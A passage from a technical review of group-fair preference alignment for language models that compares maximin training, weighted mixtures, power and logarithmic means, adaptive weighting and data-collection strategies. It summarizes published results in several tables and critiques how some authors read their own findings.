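| DSP, ordinary | 69.7 | 78.4 | 77.1 |
| DSP, minority weighted up | 72.7 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| DSP, then minority only | 82.7 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| DSP, PAFO | 74.5 | 78.7 | 78.1 |

Giving the minority extra weight helps both groups on the first dataset. On DSP, overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points for each point the minority gains. Continuing to train on the minority alone makes the majority the worst-served group on DSP. The minimum group accuracy falls by 20 points, and the average falls too.

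PAFO first trains such specialists, then uses them to teach a single new model. The new model learns to reproduce the majority model's reward differences on majority choices and the minority specialist's on minority choices, while still fitting the recorded choices. PAFO needs group labels only during training. It had the highest overall accuracy and the highest worst-group accuracy of the seven methods on both datasets, so choosing the best method for the worst-off group meant no loss of overall accuracy. But Zhao and colleagues measured how well reward models predict choices and trained no policy, so the effect on users' satisfaction is unknown.

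### Whom to ask next

Collecting more choices from the small group addresses the problem directly, but developers with a limited budget must decide whom to ask. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study this decision for a single linear prediction model that serves two groups. They find that limited data can raise one group's error and lower the other's even when the weighted total hardly changes. A developer can therefore choose weights meant to protect a small group and still get a model that favors the large one.

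The best division of the budget depends on whether the developer knows the distribution of each group's features. If so, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting more observations from groups that have a high weight in the objective, noisy outcomes or more variable features. If not, and the groups differ greatly, the budget should be split more evenly. They find similar effects in logistic regression, which has the same mathematical form as a Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards. However, their analysis covers weighted averages of the groups' errors, not maximin training of a policy.

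*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for choosing which comparisons people should answer when an AI model labels the rest. The method estimates which AI labels are likely to be wrong and asks people about those comparisons first. It can give extra priority to a chosen group or to people whose preferences the labels represent badly. The main tests used four collections of simulated people, with dataset labels standing in for human answers to 20 percent of the comparisons.

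Choosing questions well helped the worst-represented people far more than giving them priority did. In the Africa collection, random questions gave an average label quality of 85.5 percent overall and 81.8 percent for the worst-represented tenth of people. Choosing questions with the new method, set to maximize the average, raised these to 90.4 and 87.5 percent. Adding priority for badly represented people then raised the worst tenth's label quality by only 0.08 to 0.29 points across the four collections. But the priority was mild, since someone at 80 percent counted about 1.6 times as much as someone at 90 percent.

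Also giving double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of people raised that group's label quality by 3.7 to 4.1 points and lowered the average by 0.11 to 0.20 points. The average therefore fell by 0.03 to 0.05 points for each point the group gained, but the favored group was not the worst off. The worst-represented tenth became worse off in three of the four collections.

Ding and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on the resulting labels and measured how well the policies predicted preferences on new comparisons. In the two collections where they varied the priorities, the average score and the scores for the worst tenth and the favored group each changed by at most 0.13 points across four settings. Their method scored at least 0.37 points higher than asking random questions. In this test, favoring one group during data collection barely affected the average, but it also did little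 to improve the trained policy for that group.

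## Objectives between the average and the minimum

Developers who find that maximin training lowers average satisfaction too much can use one of several training objectives between the average and the minimum, similar to α-fairness in operations research. These objectives give the worst-off group part of the protection that maximin does, with a smaller loss of average satisfaction.

### A weighted sum of the two

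Ramesh and colleagues propose the simplest mixture in an appendix to their work on group-robust preference optimization:

$$\min_\pi\;(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi)+\chi\,\max_g L_g(\pi).$$

Here $L_g$ is the DPO loss on group $g$'s choices, $\mu_g$ is the group's weight in the average, and the developer picks $\chi$ between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average loss when $\chi=0$ and the worst group's loss when $\chi=1$. In between, every group keeps some influence. For example, with two equally weighted groups and $\chi=0.3$, each group's weight in an update stays between 0.35 and 0.65.

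The developer can apply the same mixture to rewards by maximizing $(1-\chi)A(\pi)+\chi W(\pi)$. The table adds two invented reviews to the film-review example, in which the majority is 80 percent of people.

| Review | Majority / minority reward | Average | Minimum | Chosen when χ is | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long rave | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | below 0.06 | 0% |
| Half-length rave | 0.90 / 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.06 to 0.29 | 2.5% |
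| Short rave | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.50 | 12.5% |
| Two warm sentences | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | above 0.50 | 25% |

The first switch gives the minority half of the gain it would get from the maximin policy, with a tenth of the loss in average satisfaction. The last switch adds only a sixth of that gain and accounts for half of the loss. The choice jumps from one review to the next because this example has no KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy would shift gradually as $\chi$ rises.

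If the utility set is convex, the first gains for the worst-off group lower average satisfaction by no more per unit than later gains do. A developer could toss a coin before each conversation to choose between the utilitarian optimum and the maximin policy. This would lose half as much average satisfaction as always using the maximin policy, and it would give the worst-off group at least half the gain. A well-chosen intermediate policy would do at least as well.

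The parameter $\chi$ also limits the loss in average satisfaction relative to the utilitarian optimum. The chosen policy loses at most $\chi/(1-\chi)$ points of average satisfaction for each point the minimum gains, because otherwise the utilitarian optimum would score higher on the mixed objective. At $\chi=0.25$ the limit is a third of a point. A developer can therefore set $\chi$ by deciding how much average satisfaction they would give up, at most, to raise the worst-off group's satisfaction by one point, without knowing the actual loss in advance.

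When the worst-off group is indifferent between two responses, MaxMin-RLHF can ignore everyone else's preferences. Setting $\chi$ just below 1 fixes this flaw, because the average term then decides between the two responses. But any $\chi$ above zero still requires the groups' rewards to be measured from a common zero. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. In their method, the prompt names the group, so $\chi$ affects only how the groups share limited data and model capacity.

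### Averages that lean toward low scores

Xiong and Singh use a different family, the power means:

$$M_p=\Big(\sum_g w_g r_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1.$$

Suppose nurses have a reward of 1, patients have 0.25, and the two groups count equally. The power mean is 0.625 at $p=1$, which is the ordinary average. It falls to 0.56 at $p=0.5$ and 0.40 at $p=-1$, and it approaches the minimum of 0.25 as $p$ goes to minus infinity. When groups count equally, maximizing the power mean is equivalent to maximizing α-fairness with $p=1-\alpha$.

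In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a logarithmic alternative, $\frac{1}{a}\log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{a r_g}\big)$ for $N$ groups. It approaches the ordinary average as $a$ goes to zero and the minimum as $a$ goes to minus infinity. At $a=-10$, the nurses and patients get 0.32.

Power means require nonnegative rewards, and adding a constant to all rewards can change which policy they favor. The logarithmic formula accepts negative rewards, and adding a constant to all rewards shifts its result by that constant without changing which policy it favors. It is therefore better suited to rewards learned from comparisons, whose zero point is arbitrary. Neither family solves the problem if each group has its own arbitrary zero.

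Negative rewards were a problem in Xiong and Singh's experiments, which balanced objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than groups of people. When they trained Llama-2-7B directly on the power mean with $p=0.5$, they had to replace negative rewards with zero. Across five sets of weights, the resulting models ended 0.56 to 1.53 away from the target for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.02 to 0.23 for their own method. Their method starts with one trained model per objective and repeatedly shifts weight toward the objectives that fall short. It then combines the models by multiplying their response probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, so a developer can change $p$ without training a new model.

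Xiong and Singh also compared their method with MaxMin-RLHF when both aimed for the highest minimum. On harmlessness and humor, their method scored 1.10 and 1.30, and MaxMin-RLHF scored 1.53 and 1.15. MaxMin-RLHF had the higher minimum here, although Xiong and Singh describe their own results as better. On harmlessness and helpfulness, their method scored 0.03 and 0.50, and MaxMin-RLHF scored −0.14 and 0.39. In both comparisons, the method with the higher minimum also had the higher average.

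### Weights that follow the scores

Adaptive aggregation changes the groups' weights during training. Srewa and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Keep a running score $h_g$ for each group, made up of 80 percent of its previous value and 20 percent of the group's latest average score.
2. Give each group a weight $v_g$ proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$, with the weights summing to 1.
3. Reward each answer with $\log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{v_g r_g}\big)$, where $r_g$ is group $g$'s score for that answer.
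4. If the groups' scores are nearly equal, use their plain average instead.

If two groups have running scores of 0.70 and 0.80, the first group gets 73 percent of the weight. If the scores are 0.78 and 0.80, the first group gets 55 percent. The rule therefore differs only slightly from the average when groups score similarly. With many groups, each $v_g$ is small, and the logarithmic formula is almost a weighted average.

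### Four rules on the same survey questions

In their 2025 evaluation, Srewa and colleagues compared this rule with training on the mean, the minimum and the maximum of the groups' scores. They trained Gemma-2-2B on 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, treating each country as a group. They simulated federated training, in which each country scores the model's answers itself and sends back only the scores, which keeps its survey data private. The prompt doesn't name a country, so one answer has to serve every country.

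In the ranking task, the model orders the possible answers from most to least popular and earns points for each answer in exactly the right place. With four answers, the first place is worth 4 points out of 10, the second 3, the third 2 and the last 1. A random order scores 0.25 on average. The table shows the scores of models trained on three different rewards, first averaged over countries and then for the worst-served country. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.50 on average and 0.41 for the worst-served country.

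| Reward used in training | Mean | Minimum | Maximum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options in the right place | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.45 |
| Agreement in overall order | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.47 / 0.42 |
| Whole ranking right or wrong | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

Training on the minimum gave the lowest average in every row. The worst-served country always did better when the model trained on the maximum, which rewards an answer for pleasing the best-served country, than when it trained on the minimum. If the choice of rule had determined these results, training on the minimum should have served that country better. Either the countries' rankings are so similar that improving answers for one country improves them for all, or differences between training runs outweigh the differences between rules.

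Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule with the reward in the first row. The rule has the highest average in that row, but training on the mean served the worst-off country better. In their discussion, they give the adaptive rule's worst-group score as 0.61, but their results table lists 0.61 as its average and 0.45 as its worst-group score.

The results for predicted answer shares are harder to interpret because two of the rewards are distances, for which lower is better. In the published formulas, the minimum distance belongs to the best-served country, so the labels "minimum" and "maximum" may be reversed for those rewards.

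### Why training on the minimum failed to help the worst-off group

*APPA*, the 2026 follow-up, repeats the comparison with three models and adds a second survey, with Americans grouped by characteristics such as religion, income and party. Scores for answer shares are one minus the distance between the model's shares and the group's, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence for countries and Wasserstein distance for US groups. Each cell again gives the average score, then the worst group's score.

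| Task and groups | Model | Mean | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| Ranking, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
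| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |
| Answer shares, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Answer shares, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |

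The adaptive rule gives the worst group a higher score than training on the minimum does in nine of these eleven settings, and it has the highest average in ten. Outside the table, the exception is Qwen on US answer shares, where training on the minimum had the higher average, 0.823 against 0.780.

For a developer choosing among the three finished models, the price of fairness would be zero in eight settings, because the adaptive model has both the highest average and the highest minimum. In the US rankings, it would be 2.9 percent for Gemma, 13.0 percent for Llama and 4.9 percent for Qwen. In each of these three cases, choosing the model with the highest minimum would raise the worst group's score by less than 0.01, and the worst-group scores are close to what a random order would get.

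On the country rankings, Llama's worst-group score fell from 0.450 before reinforcement learning on the minimum to 0.431 after it. No available policy can have a higher minimum than an exact maximin policy, so the runs that trained on the minimum did not maximize it.

One possible cause is that training may have used the lowest score on each question, not the lowest average over all questions. If this were the main cause, the rule should do worst on the US rankings, where groups' scores differ most within a question. But its worst-group scores there are on average 0.004 higher than the adaptive rule's, while on the other three tasks they are 0.022 to 0.039 lower.

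Srewa and colleagues offer another explanation, that training on the minimum discards the scores of all groups but one and can stall. Discarded scores may explain part of the pattern but not all of it, because in ten of eleven settings the adaptive rule also achieved a higher mean than training on the mean, which discards no scores.

The KL penalty may also have been stronger relative to the reward under the adaptive formula. If eight equally weighted groups all give an answer 0.8, the mean rule gives a reward of 0.8, while the adaptive formula gives 0.1. The same penalty coefficient would then have about eight times as much relative weight and keep the adaptive policy closer to the reference model, unless the later standardization of rewards cancels the difference. Staying closer could improve scores on new questions if the other runs over-optimized. Training on the mean divided by the number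 of groups would test this.

Chance could also plausibly explain the adaptive rule's advantage. On the country rankings, training Gemma on the mean gave the worst-served country a score of 0.47 in the 2025 evaluation and 0.359 in *APPA*. The training settings differed, but the base model, survey and scoring formula were the same. That gap of 0.11 is larger than any difference between rules in either table, so developers would need repeated runs before they could rely on the advantage.

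These scores all measure how closely the language model matches a small model's predictions of how each group would answer a survey, not satisfaction with a chatbot's responses.

The average loss from fairness also tends to look small when the task is to predict what share of people would give an answer. Suppose a majority makes up 80 percent of the population, and 20 percent of the majority and 80 percent of the minority would answer yes. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 32 percent. Raising it to 38 percent increases the average error by 0.0036 and reduces the minority's by 0.054, 15 times as much. A smooth score is almost flat near the best average, so small moves toward the worst-off group barely worsen the average. Expected reward from a choice between two responses has no such flat region, because it changes in proportion to how often the model gives each one.

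### A fairness term for factual accuracy

In *TriAlign*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to make a personalized model equally accurate for everyone by adding a fairness term to its training. The term is the sum of the logarithms of the groups' rewards, as in proportional fairness. They trained Qwen3-4B on conversations among simulated people from 75 overlapping social groups and compared it with a model trained without the term.

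On StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, the term raised mean accuracy from 70.8 to 78.8 percent and worst-group accuracy from 61.3 to 77.3 percent. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the mean rose from 78.6 to 80.5 percent and the worst group from 71.3 to 80.0 percent. There was little reason to expect a trade-off, since the correct answer is the same for every group and the model is given the user's group. In the update Nguyen and colleagues derive, the term also gives more weight to any answer with a high return, so it may have raised accuracy by helping the model learn from better examples.

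### Ratings from people

An early test with human raters found no difference between welfare functions. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), a 70-billion-parameter model took people's opinions on a question and wrote statements that they might all accept. The main version sampled 16 statements and selected the one with the highest predicted average agreement. Participants preferred its statements to those of the baseline models, even when the comparison used only the least satisfied person in each group.

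In a separate experiment, changing the welfare function used to select the statement made no reliable difference to average or minimum agreement. Perhaps the statement that pleased people most on average usually pleased the strongest dissenter too. Alternatively, the predicted ratings may have been too inaccurate, or the raters too few, to reveal a difference between the rules. Selecting from 16 finished statements also leaves less room for the rules to differ than training a policy does.

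In a later study with many more human judgments, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Raters disagreed about the same response in about 85 percent of cases. Fine-tuning on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than fine-tuning on majority votes. However, toxicity is not a measure of average or worst-group satisfaction, and majority voting also left less training data, at most 1,761 labels compared with 5,475 individual toxicity ratings.

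Ratings from different groups aren't automatically comparable, even on the same scale. Men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. A maximin rule based on these ratings would treat women as the worse-served group, whether they experienced more harm or just used the scale more strictly.

### Average and worst-group results for each rule

The table lists rules with published results for both the average and the worst group, compared with a model trained on the mean, on pooled data or without the rule. The changes are calculated from the published scores, and ranges cover all the settings tested. None of these changes is a price of fairness, because no study established that its baseline was the utilitarian optimum.

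| Rule | Source and measure | Baseline | Change in average | Change for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Srewa and colleagues, 2025 rankings | Mean | −0.05 to −0.02 | −0.03 to +0.01 |
| Maximum | Same | Mean | −0.04 to +0.05 | −0.02 to +0.04 |
| Adaptive | Same | Mean | −0.01 to +0.03 | −0.02 to +0.02 |
| Minimum | *APPA*, eleven settings | Mean | −0.075 to +0.084 | −0.013 to +0.080 |
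| Adaptive | Same | Mean | −0.015 to +0.098 | +0.006 to +0.103 |
| Sum of logarithms | Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy on two tests | Same training without the term | +1.9 and +8.0 points | +8.7 and +16.0 points |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Chakraborty and colleagues, win rates | Pooled reward model | +0.7 to +5.1 points | +0.8 to +13.5 points |
| Extra weight for the minority | Zhao and colleagues, reward-model accuracy on two datasets | Ordinary training | −1.3 and +1.1 points | +3.0 points on both |
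| PAFO | Same | Ordinary training | +1.0 and +2.2 points | +4.8 and +4.7 points |
| GLHF | Brodkey and colleagues, coffee ratings | NLHF without group labels | +1.3% | From 78% to 93% of its best fixed mix |
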